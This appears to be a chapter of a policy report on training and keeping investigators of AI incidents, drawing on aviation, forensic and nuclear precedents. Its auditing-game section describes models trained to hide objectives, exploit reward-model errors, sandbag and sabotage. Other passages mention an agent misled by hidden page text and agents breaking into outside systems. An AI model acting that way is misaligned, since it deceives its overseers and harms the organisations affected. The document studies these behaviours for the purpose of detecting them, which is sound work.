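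ICAO's *Manual on Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation Training* (2024) replaced its earlier guidelines and added a model of the competencies an investigator should have. AIB Ghana's *Investigator Training Manual* (2024), which is based on ICAO's manual, has two main phases, basic and advanced, and lists ten competencies, including interviewing, critical thinking and control of evidence. A supervisor has to sign off each task before an investigator may do it unsupervised. AAIB Mongolia's *Training Manual* (2026) keeps the older four phases alongside ICAO's competencies. The sign-off rule is probably the most useful part for other fields, because it requires people to show that they can do a task, whereas a certificate may only show that they attended a course.

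In the United States, the NTSB opened a training centre in Ashburn, Virginia, in 2003. Its courses, including one on interviewing, lasted from one day to two weeks. NTSB staff developed and taught most of them, and most of the students came from outside the agency. The centre had a laboratory the size of a football field, where investigators examined the complete wreckage of a Cessna in 2004. Instructors there also taught with the reconstructed wreckage of TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996, until the agency retired it in 2021. More recently, the agency has added a learning track on emerging transport technologies, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025).

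For a major accident, the NTSB sends a *go-team*, a group of specialists who take turns being on call around the clock. An investigator-in-charge heads the team, which can range from three people to more than a dozen. Each specialist leads the work in one field, such as engines, weather or human performance. A newcomer therefore learns one field thoroughly and sees how the investigator-in-charge combines its findings with those from other fields.

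Aviation is an imperfect model for training investigators. Cranfield University's *The need for new training guidelines* notes that safety investigators get little training compared with people in other aviation jobs.

### What carries over to AI

Task-by-task sign-off would work for AI investigators with almost no change. So would dividing up the technology, with one specialist keeping up with Anthropic's models and agent software and another following OpenAI's. ICAO also recommends that investigators observe major cases abroad, and a regulator could send a recruit to work on an inquiry at UK AISI.

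Recruiting from experienced practitioners is harder than in aviation. An airline captain may have flown for 20 years, but nobody has run agents built on language models for that long. AI systems also change much faster than aircraft. Airlines fly some types for decades, so a course on one stays useful, whereas OpenAI deactivated the main model in the Hugging Face attack before METR could test it.

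The largest difference between training aviation investigators and training AI investigators is the supply of cases. The NTSB has to respond to more than 1,300 new accidents a year, most of them small. In the 2024 fiscal year, its family-assistance staff supported 807 investigations, and the agency launched a team for 13 of them. A new investigator can learn on light-aircraft accidents long before an airliner crashes. AI incidents are common enough, but few reach a public investigator with their records intact, and the narrower reporting rules leave out near misses, which would make good first cases.

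The published accounts are often poor teaching material as well. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University compared AI incident records with those in aviation and cybersecurity, and found that the AI records often lack descriptive information about the systems and rely on second-hand accounts. Turri's talk on the comparison appears in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, the programme of its May 2026 workshop. METR's and UK AISI's reports are much better, as is the NTSB's on the Tempe crash, but three cases are too few for a course, so AI investigators will have to do much of their early practice on invented ones.

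### A curriculum for AI investigators

No public body seems to have published a full curriculum for this work. The one below combines ICAO's structure with the skills that the 2026 incidents required, and the lengths given are untested estimates.

| Block | Weeks | What trainees learn | How they pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence handling | 2 | Copying logs and disks, recording who has held them, putting actions in order | Build a timeline from three disagreeing clocks and spot a forged entry |
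| Agent architecture | 3 | How models, instructions, tools and permissions fit together | Build an agent, then find the faults in five broken ones |
| Statistics of replay | 2 | Planning reruns, comparing rates, allowing for linked runs | Explain what a set of reruns can and can't show |
| Directing AI readers | 1 | Using AI to search transcripts, and checking its work | Find the errors that a teacher has planted in an AI summary |
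| Interviewing | 1 | Questioning engineers, managers and users | Interview an actor playing a nervous engineer with a lawyer present |
| Report writing | 1 | Separating facts, inferences and uncertainty | Write two pages from which an outsider makes the right decision |
| Mock investigation | 2 | Doing all of it in a team | Explain an invented incident whose cause the teachers know |

These blocks are for specialists. They total twelve weeks, which a public body could spread over a year so that trainees work on real cases between blocks.

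The evidence block should begin with what to record before an incident. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity warned at the NIST workshop that forensics on agents fails without a "reproducibility envelope captured before the incident". This means keeping everything needed for a replay, including the outside material the agent read. Trainees should therefore practise writing instructions on what an organisation should record while its agents are behaving normally, and a notice, sent in the first hour after an incident, that lists what nobody may delete.

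The statistics block can use real numbers. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in 2026 and identified three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. If each incident was a single run, an automated search that caught all three but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other runs would raise 141 false alarms. Only about 2% of the flagged runs would be real incidents, so a trainee's report that "a 99.9% accurate tool flagged this run" would be true but very misleading.

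Trainees should also learn to decide, before they start, how many reruns they need. If the pump agent's true error rates are 3.5% with the hidden text and 0.5% without it, they would need about 400 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. Someone who stops at 200 may get an ambiguous result that a defence lawyer could challenge.

Investigators need to interview the people involved because an agent's records won't show why a manager switched off the approval step. ICAO's guidelines recommend open questions and careful listening, and the NTSB taught *cognitive interviewing*, in which witnesses mentally return to the scene and describe it in their own words before the interviewer asks detailed questions. Trainees can also question the model as an experiment, but its answers are new output rather than memories of the incident.

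Investigators also need to question their own AI tools. In *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Transport Accident Investigations*, Ziakkas, Henneberry and Lekea (2025) argue that investigators need enough data literacy to be as sceptical of a model as of a human witness. They suggest using realistic cases to teach skills that an examiner can observe, such as interpreting a confidence interval or recognising *overfitting*, where a model has learned the quirks of its training examples and fails on new ones. They would then check whether people use these skills in live investigations. The advice is sensible, but they give no measurements of how much such training improves anyone's work.

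Lead investigators would take the same course and then an advanced one. ICAO expects the person in charge to end a line of inquiry when further spending would add little to safety. That habit is hard to teach through lectures, so an exercise could give a lead five days, a fixed computing budget and more hypotheses than the team can test. The lead would also have to decide whether the evidence is good enough to publish, as METR's team did when its first transcripts turned out to be missing most of the attack.

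Officials could manage with one or two days, most of it spent on decisions. They would read short findings, some of them flawed, and practise asking a few questions:

- Does the finding establish which system acted, who was running it, why it acted or who is answerable?
- Which records did the investigators ask for and not get?
- What other explanation did they test, and how?
- How many reruns did they do, and under what conditions?
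- If the finding is wrong, who gets hurt by acting on it, and who by waiting?

Judges would need more training time on the last step, from evidence to decision, because a rate from 200 reruns does not directly show whether the agent's behaviour caused a particular loss.

### What was available in 2026

Most guidance available in 2026 is for organisations that run AI systems and need to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Much less is for outsiders who have to explain what happened.

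At NIST's workshop, Raunak and Cihon asked whether the existing guidance was sufficient, and listed guides from several bodies as a starting point. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon's cloud business, argued that responders can apply their normal planning cycle to new assets and new kinds of failure, so AI incidents don't need a new discipline. He also warned that the machine-learning engineers whom responders depend on may never have taken part in an incident response, and he wanted them included in practice exercises. Lambros took a similar view and thought that starting from scratch would be as much a mistake as changing nothing. If they are right, a public body can start from its existing cyber team, which is much cheaper than building a new one.

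The "fly-away kits" in the US AI Action Plan are one example of the technical capabilities that incident response teams should have, but the plan doesn't specify what goes in one. Judging by the 2026 cases, a useful kit would include equipment for copying disks, a computer that can run a downloadable model offline, draft letters demanding that companies preserve their records, and an account for commercial models with a spending limit. These are all ordinary items, but the team has to practise with them, because a downloadable model is little help during an incident if nobody on the team has used one to read a log.

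The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) extends ordinary incident response to AI. It covers agents and the whole supply chain, and assumes that some incidents will happen despite precautions. According to its Japanese summary, the book centres on the ability to observe how a system behaves while it runs and the ability to isolate the faulty part. Observation helps investigators because an operator who can observe an agent probably has records of it. Isolating the fault can hinder the investigation if the operator wipes a machine in the process, so investigators and operators should train together.

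*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) presents recommendations from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. It cites an analysis of 169 AI incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. These non-attack incidents included biased decisions, user error and data that had changed since the system was trained. A course that taught only attacks would have been little help with most of the incidents, although press reports are a patchy sample and nearly all of these cases predate modern agents.

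CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held two tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imaginary incident, to help it write its AI playbook. It tested a draft in the second. Microsoft hosted one exercise and the AI company Scale AI the other. Such exercises don't teach anyone to analyse a transcript, but they are an inexpensive way to find out whether staff know whom to call, and would have been useful practice for Services Australia.

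Courses for officials mostly cover subjects other than attribution. The NTSB (2024) encouraged its staff to use a government-wide AI training series that covers leadership, purchasing and development. It had no AI uses to report at the time and restricted generative AI because of concerns about reliability. That was a reasonable precaution for crash reports, but an agency that never uses these tools will struggle to check someone else's use of them. For judges, the US Federal Judicial Center published an introduction to AI in 2023, and UNESCO offers an online course on AI and the rule of law. INTERPOL and the UN's crime research institute have produced a toolkit for police forces that want to use AI responsibly. An official who had worked through all of this material would know a good deal about AI but would have had little practice in judging a finding about why an AI agent took a particular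 action.

### Practice on cases with a known answer

A trainee who investigates a real incident may never find out whether their conclusion was right. An *auditing game* avoids this problem. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is.

Anthropic ran a game of this kind in 2025. The organisers trained a language model to exploit known errors in a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers during training, and not to reveal that it was doing so. One resulting habit was recommending bottled water too often. Four teams then investigated the model. Between them, they tested its behaviour, used tools to look inside it and searched its training data. Three found the hidden objective. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied heavily on samples of the training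 data, and the team without them failed. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, but the result fits METR's request for the right to search training data after an incident.

People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that Anthropic researchers therefore built to play it repeatedly. A single agent won 13% of the time and tended to stick to its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents separately and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The result comes from software, but people also get attached to their first theory, so lead investigators could have two specialists study the evidence separately before they compare notes.

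UK AISI set a harder problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A team of three or four people had to work out which of five models were hiding their abilities in tests. Two were, and two of the other three had odd habits meant to attract suspicion. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified one model correctly. It suspected all three models that were hiding nothing, and it judged one of the two that were hiding abilities to be the only model fit for use. The organisers then gave the team another 80 person-hours and let it retrain the models, which is a powerful way to bring out hidden abilities. This time the team classified two of the five correctly.

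Capable people got this bad result, which is a good argument for including innocent models in every exercise, because trainees who see only guilty ones will learn to assume guilt. The game also had a referee who graded how clearly the team presented its evidence, and a training course should copy that too.

Investigators did much better in a later game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditing agent sorted all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and scores identified only one saboteur. The agent had found damning transcripts for the other two, but averages and summaries of thousands of transcripts obscured them. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.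 The game was easier because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide and because the researcher does similar audits for Anthropic as part of the job.

| Game | Investigators | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, 2025 | Four human teams | Three succeeded |
| Same game | AI agents | 13% alone, 42% combined |
| Hidden abilities, 2025 | One team, 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models correct |
| Same game, with retraining allowed | Same team, 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 correct |
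| Open sabotage, 2026 | One person with an AI agent, two hours | 5 of 5 correct |

A training school would need many such models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56, made by training each of 14 hidden behaviours into a model in four different ways. Trainees could look up the hidden behaviours of these models, but a school could use the same methods to make private ones. One method uses about 6,000 example conversations for each behaviour, which an AI model can generate.

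*AuditBench* also gives reason to doubt that better tools will replace training. Some tools produced good clues when tested alone but did not help an AI investigator solve the case. The investigator used them too little, could not pick out the useful results or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Teachers should watch for the same failures in human trainees.

Players of auditing games look for what a model tends to do, while investigators usually have to explain a single event. A school could fill this important gap with mock incidents. To recreate the pump order, a teacher would run a purchasing agent on a page with hidden text, delete some of the logs, add a false lead about a disgruntled employee and give the trainees the resulting evidence.

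### Testing the investigators

Accredited forensic laboratories regularly take *proficiency tests*, in which examiners analyse samples whose source the organisers know. Researchers can also use this method to measure the accuracy of a whole profession. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 169 fingerprint examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons where the prints came from different people, and wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of those where the prints came from the same person. These two error rates matter differently to a court and to a detective. Tests for people who investigate AI systems should likewise measure both how often they blame the wrong cause and how often they miss the right one.

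Examiners who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual. Since the mid-2010s, the Houston Forensic Science Center has therefore slipped mock cases into its analysts' normal work. A body that investigates AI incidents could do the same with an invented incident, as long as the file was convincing and someone stepped in before the incident was reported to a minister.

A colleague's check of a finding is weaker than it looks if the colleague already knows the first person's conclusion. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer who had nothing to do with the attack. Other FBI examiners confirmed the match, but they knew the first examiner's conclusion. The Spanish police later identified the print as another man's. When a second specialist checks a finding about why an AI agent acted, the lead investigator should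 give them the evidence but not the first specialist's answer.

Testing individual investigators fairly would take a long time. Someone who guessed by coin toss would sort all five of UK AISI's models correctly 3% of the time, and would get one or none right 19% of the time. A test on five models is therefore weak evidence of a person's skill. An investigator would have to judge 60 cases without a mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that their error rate is below about 5%. UK AISI's team spent 48 person-hours per model, so 60 equally difficult cases would take one person more than a year and a half.

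A more realistic scheme would test parts of the job often and whole cases rarely. An examiner could set dozens of short exercises in one day on forged log entries or misleading AI summaries. Full mock investigations would test the team, and the body could publish its combined results from several years, including its mistakes.

### Skills that go out of date

A course written in 2026 could be out of date before its first class finishes, because the tools change that fast. Between 2025 and 2026, AI models became so much better at finding the decisive error in a failed agent run that a trainee who had learned the limits of the 2025 tools would have been wrong about the 2026 tools.

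Other parts of the job change much more slowly. ICAO's 2003 guidelines stayed in force for 21 years, through large changes in aircraft. NIST's guide to handling computer security incidents went unrevised from 2012 to 2025, according to Nelson. These gaps were partly due to neglect, and Cranfield University had called for new aviation guidelines. But an investigator trained in 2003 would still know how to protect evidence, interview a witness and test a theory against its rivals, and new AI models will not change the arithmetic of false alarms.

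The four weeks of the twelve-week curriculum spent on agent architecture and directing AI readers would go out of date fastest. A school could keep this material out of textbooks, replace the exercises every six months and make the sign-offs for those tasks expire after a year. AIB Ghana's manual already requires continuation training when new technology or techniques arrive.

A refresher course would not be enough if changes in AI models made a method unusable. Models might stop producing reasoning that people can read, or become so good at recognising tests that investigators learn little from replay. Investigators would then have to develop new methods with researchers. They would at least notice the problem early if their instructors also worked on live cases, as many of the NTSB's did. But if specialists spend one day a week teaching or keeping their own knowledge current, a team of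 ten can do the casework of eight, and whoever sets its budget needs to know that from the start.

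## Hiring specialists and keeping them

Training helps only if people take the jobs and stay, and METR struggles to hire even though no civil service rules limit its pay. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* recounts that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that it was short of people rather than money. It had about 35 employees and was offering up to $503,000 a year. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that Barnes would ideally make the team many times larger. METR has since secured commitments of about $71 million over six months. If each employee costs $600,000 a year in all, that would fund a staff of 35 for more than three years.

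In August METR advertised for people to investigate AI incidents, at $402,048 to $578,583 a year. According to the advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, applicants need to have handled severe security incidents from start to finish. They must also be able to follow an intruder through cloud systems, understand how developers train and run models, and write findings that stand up to scrutiny. Experience of formal investigations, such as the NTSB's, is only a bonus.

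Many people have one of these skills, but METR is paying for the combination. A public body might do better to hire a digital forensics specialist and a machine-learning engineer to work as a pair. At UK AISI's top rate, their salaries would total about $390,000, slightly less than METR's minimum for one person.

### Public pay against AI company pay

| Body | Staff | Specialists' pay |
|---|---|---|
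| METR | About 35 | $286,000–$503,000; up to $579,000 for incident investigators |
| UK AISI | 100 or more | £65,000–£145,000 (up to about $195,000) |
| CAISI | A few dozen at most, judging by its budget | Up to $197,200 under the usual federal cap |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025 | From roughly €4,000 a month for contract staff, before allowances |
| NTSB | About 400 | Up to $197,200 under the usual federal cap |

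The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It hired many of its technology specialists as contract agents, who can normally work for the Commission for no more than six years. An investigator may therefore have to leave when the office most needs their experience.

UK AISI pays above the civil service scale by adding a technical allowance to each salary. Its *Expression of Interest*, a call for people with ideas about controlling and investigating future agents, gives the top salary as £74,605 of base pay plus an allowance of £70,395. The employer's pension contribution applies only to the base and comes to about £21,600. *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a 2025 advert copied on IT Jobs Watch, gave a base £5,835 lower and an allowance £5,835 higher, so the top salary stayed at £145,000 and the only gain was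 a slightly larger pension. METR's advertised pay rose over a similar period, from up to $450,000 in *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, seen in December 2025, to up to $503,000 in *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* the following August, although the jobs differ.

AISI could afford to pay more. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million, and paying 100 people the top salary of £145,000 would take 22% of that. The staff may be larger, since the New York Times counted about 100 employees but the institute claims more than 100 technical staff alone. Even 200 people on the top salary would take less than half the budget. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The harder problem is probably political, because matching METR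 would mean paying an engineer around twice as much as the prime minister.

Some good people do accept lower pay to work for the government. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that many of AISI's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. AISI can offer them early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and influence over government decisions. Public bodies can't hire the best-paid researchers. *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar* (Renbarger and Weber, 2026) reports that even companies building products on other firms' models were making eight-figure offers, and that one reportedly hired an intern for $20 million. A public investigating body needs a few dozen people who would rather do this work, and it has to pay them enough to afford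 a home in London or Washington.

Some AISI recruits called the job a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. Stress may also drive people out. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, describes several AISI employees on sick leave because of stress, caused partly by a heavy schedule of testing unreleased models. One former employee said that believing you work on the world's most important problem can make a workplace toxic. Higher pay would do little to reduce this stress, but more staff and limits on being on call might help.

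### Vetting, shares and politics

Public bodies also hire slowly. The average US federal hire took about 100 days in 2023, and a top-secret clearance typically took around eight months in 2024 and 2025. An AI company can make an offer within weeks. UK AISI requires everyone to pass a basic security check and strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorism check. The 2025 job required a higher clearance, which takes at least two years' residence in the UK, and applicants had to be willing to undergo the most intrusive vetting. Those conditions rule out most of the people working on AI in California, at least at first. While the checks go on, a recruit could start on incidents with public evidence, such as the RubyGems attack.

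Rules on company shares discourage the people who know the models best from joining government. US law makes it a crime for federal employees to work on a matter that affects their financial interests, with an exemption for small holdings in publicly traded companies. Someone leaving an AI company may own shares they can't easily sell, and may lose others they were due to receive. An engineer due to receive $2 million of shares over four years gives up $1 million by leaving after two.

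Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a valuation of $900 billion. New shares issued since then would have diluted an early stake, but by selling he still gave up a large gain.

A body could let staff keep shares in a former employer and exclude them from cases involving that company. If five members of a team of 20 held OpenAI shares, the other 15 could still investigate OpenAI. This works as long as the team has recruited from several companies and its leader has no ties to any of them. It would not satisfy anyone who considers past employment itself a conflict of interest.

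CAISI lost a director that way in April 2026, when Collin Burns left after less than a week in the job. The White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account relayed in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had worked in government science. He resigned after about three months, for reasons nobody has made public. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, dates the confirmation of his resignation to Monday, 20 July. The next day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

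By November CAISI still had no permanent director. It had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and a budget of $10 million a year. If one employee costs $250,000 with benefits and office space, that budget pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, reports that employees had left, the centre had stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked it to report informally to the White House. Some people quoted in the story think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and prominence. But a researcher choosing between employers will notice that CAISI doesn't publish and that AISI advertises the chance to publish.

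AISI's leadership has also changed. It had an interim director in May 2026, and by the end of November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI has operated under three prime ministers, from Rishi Sunak, who founded it in 2023, to Burnham. Its funding grew under all three, which probably matters more to a specialist deciding whether to stay than who the director is.

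### What turnover does to a team of 20

Suppose a team has *N* posts, people stay for *T* years on average, and a newcomer takes *r* years to become useful. The team needs *N*/*T* hires a year. At any moment a fraction *r*/*T* of its members are still learning, so its working strength is *N*(1 − *r*/*T*).

With 20 posts, an average stay of 2.5 years and nine months to become useful, the team makes eight hires a year and has the working strength of 14 people. If people stay for eight years, it makes 2.5 hires a year and has the strength of about 18. Slow hiring makes short stays more expensive, because each departure leaves an empty desk:

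| Average stay | Hires a year if posts never stand empty | Working strength, no gaps | Working strength, six-month gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10 | 12.5 | 10.0 |
| 2.5 years | 8 | 14.0 | 11.7 |
| 4 years | 5 | 16.3 | 14.4 |
| 8 years | 2.5 | 18.1 | 17.1 |

These figures leave out the useful work newcomers usually do in their first nine months, which would raise them, and the time newcomers take from colleagues, which would lower them. If experienced staff spend one day a week teaching or keeping up with new models, a working strength of 14 falls to about 11.

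Short stays also limit how much people can learn from real cases. If the team carries out four full investigations a year with five people on each, there are 20 places to fill. With eight new recruits a year, the average recruit takes part in 2.5 investigations before leaving, and few people would be ready to lead a major inquiry after two or three cases. If longer stays cut recruitment to 2.5 people a year, each would take part in eight investigations.

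By the same rough arithmetic, a team whose members stay for eight years gets 29% more work from the same number of salaries than one whose members stay for 2.5. It could therefore pay each person 29% more without raising the cost of its work, even before counting savings on recruitment. That would raise AISI's top salary to about £188,000, or $252,000. This is still far below METR's minimum for an investigator, so nobody can know in advance whether the rise would persuade people to stay, and it would be worth paying only if it did. AISI opened in November 2023, so its own record covers only three years.

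### Special pay schemes and short tours

The US Department of Homeland Security tried to solve the problem with a separate pay system for cyber specialists. Congress authorised the system in 2014, and the department launched it in November 2021. Managers could pay up to the vice president's salary, then $255,800, and sometimes more. They could also hire people based on skills tests, without requiring a degree or a set number of years' experience. The department aimed to fill 150 posts in the first year, but after about a year it had hired only dozens of people. Thousands had applied, so the slow hiring seems to have come mainly from the new tests, the vetting and managers who didn't know the system, none of which higher pay could fix.

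Short tours let people interrupt an AI company career instead of giving it up. The US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, planned to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two years at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Partner companies agreed to consider them for jobs afterwards. Nobody can have completed a two-year term yet, so the scheme has no record on retention. By the arithmetic above, a team of 20 made up entirely of these recruits would have the strength of 12.5. Its investigators would also be hoping for jobs at companies they might have to investigate.

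Earlier US schemes show that short-term staff are vulnerable to a change of government. A hiring drive under President Biden brought more than 200 AI specialists into federal agencies by late 2024. Many lost their jobs a few months later, when the Trump administration dismissed large numbers of probationary employees. In March 2025 it also closed 18F, a government software team of about 90 people that had relied on fixed terms since 2014. A permanent investigator would have been harder, though not impossible, to dismiss.

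Fellowships have done better at recruiting people who then stay. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in US government offices since 1973, usually for a year or two. By its account, close to half go on to work in policy. Fellows choose to apply, so many might have gone into government anyway, but a year's trial lets both sides find out whether the job suits them. An investigating body could take on several fellows a year as candidates for permanent posts, without counting them among the staff it needs for a major case.

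Governments can use scholarships to secure a few years' work from specialists. Under the US CyberCorps scheme, which began around 2000, the government pays for a student's cybersecurity degree and the student owes a period of public service in return. For most of the scheme's history, the great majority of graduates found a qualifying job. In 2025, federal hiring freezes left some graduates without one, which meant their scholarships would turn into debt. A government that uses this model for AI investigators should guarantee a job along with the scholarship.

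### Secondments, reserves and university laboratories

A seconded specialist stays with their existing employer and keeps that employer's salary. The US National Science Foundation has long borrowed university researchers to run its grant programmes, under a law that allows stays of up to four years. This gets round the federal pay cap but costs more. In 2013 the foundation's inspector general found that 184 borrowed staff had cost about $6.7 million a year more than federal employees would have, or some $36,000 each. That would be a small extra cost for scarce AI skills. The law covers universities and many non-profits but not AI companies, whose employees would also be harder to treat as independent.

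Reserves give a small body extra people in an emergency. Estonia has had a volunteer cyber unit in its Defence League for more than a decade, drawn largely from people with technical day jobs. The EU has a newer reserve of private security companies that governments can call on after a serious cyberattack, and the AI Act provides for a panel of up to 60 independent scientists to advise the AI Office. But a widespread incident may also affect the reservists' own employers, who will want them at work. Reservists would be more dependable for work that can wait a few days, such as checking another team's reruns.

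The most durable arrangement is a university-run laboratory with continuous government funding. In November 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers on the internet. Within weeks the US Defense Department's research agency set up a response centre, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. CERT still operates 38 years later, and in 2023 the institute added a team for AI security incidents. CERT's staff are university employees, so the government pay scale does not apply to them. Between emergencies they study vulnerabilities, train other organisations and build tools. A public body that hires such a laboratory would still have to check who else funds it, since AI companies give universities money and computing power. It would also need at least one or two people of its own who can judge the laboratory's answers.

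### Nuclear forensics, a workforce for rare events

Nuclear forensics is the closest precedent for a profession that must be ready for rare events. Its scientists analyse smuggled nuclear material, or the debris of an explosion, to work out what it was and where it came from, which helps governments decide who was responsible. The work depends on radiochemistry, the chemistry of radioactive substances. American experts learned much of it by studying the debris of nuclear weapons tests. The United States stopped testing in 1992, and by the 2000s those experts were retiring and few universities taught the subject.

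*Nuclear Forensics: Role, State of the Art, and Program Needs* (2008), by a working group of the American Physical Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, warned that the pool of specialists was too small and shrinking. It called for enough funding to produce at least three or four new doctorates a year for ten years. *Nuclear Forensics: A Capability at Risk* (2010), from the US National Research Council, found that the field had too few people and outdated facilities. It also raised the concern that the field depended on money and laboratories belonging to the nuclear weapons programme.

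The Department of Homeland Security began a programme to develop nuclear forensics expertise in 2008, and the Nuclear Forensics and Attribution Act of February 2010 put it into law. The programme supported university courses, summer schools and doctoral fellowships, and the Act required fellows to work for two years at a national laboratory or federal agency after their doctorate. The department set a target of 35 new scientists with doctorates in the field by 2018. By the mid-2010s it was telling Congress that it was on course, and it seems to have met the target or come close.

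Recruiting 35 people in ten years, or 3.5 a year, is enough to maintain a workforce of 35 if people stay for ten years, and of 105 if they stay for thirty. Long careers were realistic for radiochemists because the national laboratories had other work for them, such as checking ageing weapons and monitoring the environment, and because technology companies were not competing to hire them. AI investigators will always have other offers, so a programme of the same size would maintain a much smaller workforce.

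After that success, Homeland Security reduced its role in nuclear forensics in the later 2010s and wound down the fellowships. At the start of 2021, a presidential memorandum put the National Nuclear Security Administration in charge of the field. Later that year, a National Academies committee published *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence*, in which the supply of specialists was again a concern.

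The programme was easy to end for two reasons. The department that paid for the fellowships did not run the laboratories that employed the scientists, so cutting the fellowships caused it no immediate difficulty. The programme also had a target with a deadline, which can make the job look finished even though people keep retiring every year. A government training AI investigators would be safer setting a target for the number of qualified people in post and putting the money in the budget of the body that needs them.

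### Naval reactors, where people stay

The US Naval Reactors programme is responsible for the nuclear reactors in the navy's submarines and aircraft carriers, from design to disposal. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran it for more than 30 years, until 1982. An executive order that year, which Congress later made permanent, set the director's term at eight years. Most of his successors have served about that long, though one left after three years to lead the navy. The programme has had eight directors since 1949, whereas CAISI had two in four months.

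The programme chooses and trains its own people. Candidates for nuclear officer posts have technical interviews at headquarters and then meet the director, who personally decides on each one. Those selected spend about six months in a classroom and another six at a training reactor. They must then qualify again on their own ship and pass a further examination before serving as its chief engineer. Headquarters also recruits young engineers straight from university for an initial five years and trains them in its own courses, including several months at a reactor engineering school. Many stay for decades, and senior engineers usually come from within.

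Five-year commitments would help an AI team even if everyone left as soon as their commitment ended, because 20 people who each stay for five years have the working strength of 17. The navy can enforce such commitments more easily than a civilian body can, and it pays nuclear-trained officers bonuses of tens of thousands of dollars a year to stay longer.

The programme reports more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. Long tenure may be only one reason, since the navy also uses conservative designs and spends heavily on maintenance. In-house qualification can also fail to catch cheating. In 2014 the navy expelled at least 34 sailors over a cheating ring that had gone unnoticed for at least seven years among staff at a reactor training site in South Carolina. Outsiders should therefore set some of the tests for AI investigators.

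Other parts of the Naval Reactors model would suit AI investigation badly. The navy has used the same basic type of reactor since the 1950s, so what an engineer learned 20 years ago is still useful, while an AI investigator's knowledge of particular AI models may be out of date within two years. Naval Reactors also oversees machines that it helped to design, whereas someone investigating an AI system has to be free to blame its designers. Most importantly, the crews and engineers of the navy's roughly 100 reactors use their skills every day, without having to wait for an accident.

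### Enough work between incidents

AI incidents alone would probably not give a large team enough practice. Suppose the team of 20 gets four cases a year that need a full investigation, and each occupies five people for three months. Those cases take five person-years of work, which is 36% of the team's time if its working strength is 14.

The team can't shrink to five people, because incidents can overlap. If the four cases arrive at random, the team has one under way on average, but two or more overlap about 26% of the time and three or more about 8%. A body with five working investigators would be short of people for about a quarter of the year. Real incidents may cluster more than this, because several companies release similar models at about the same time and attackers copy one another. A team of 14 could handle two cases at once and have four people left to start on a third.

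The investigators therefore need other work that uses the same skills to fill nearly two-thirds of their time. According to METR's advert, its investigators spend up to several weeks at a time inside an AI company, usually with one to four colleagues. Between investigations they practise, improve the methods, build tools for reading transcripts, and attack companies' monitoring systems to find weaknesses. UK AISI's staff spend most of their time testing new models, so they see agents misbehave far more often than the public hears of an incident. This is an argument for placing investigators inside a testing institute, although they would then sometimes have to examine a model that their colleagues had passed as safe.

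Near misses would be even better practice for recruits, if a regulator required organisations to report them. If the health authority had cancelled the pump order in time, two recruits could have spent a fortnight finding out why the agent placed it, with all the records intact and nobody hurt.

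## Company experts, legal powers and the choice of investigating body

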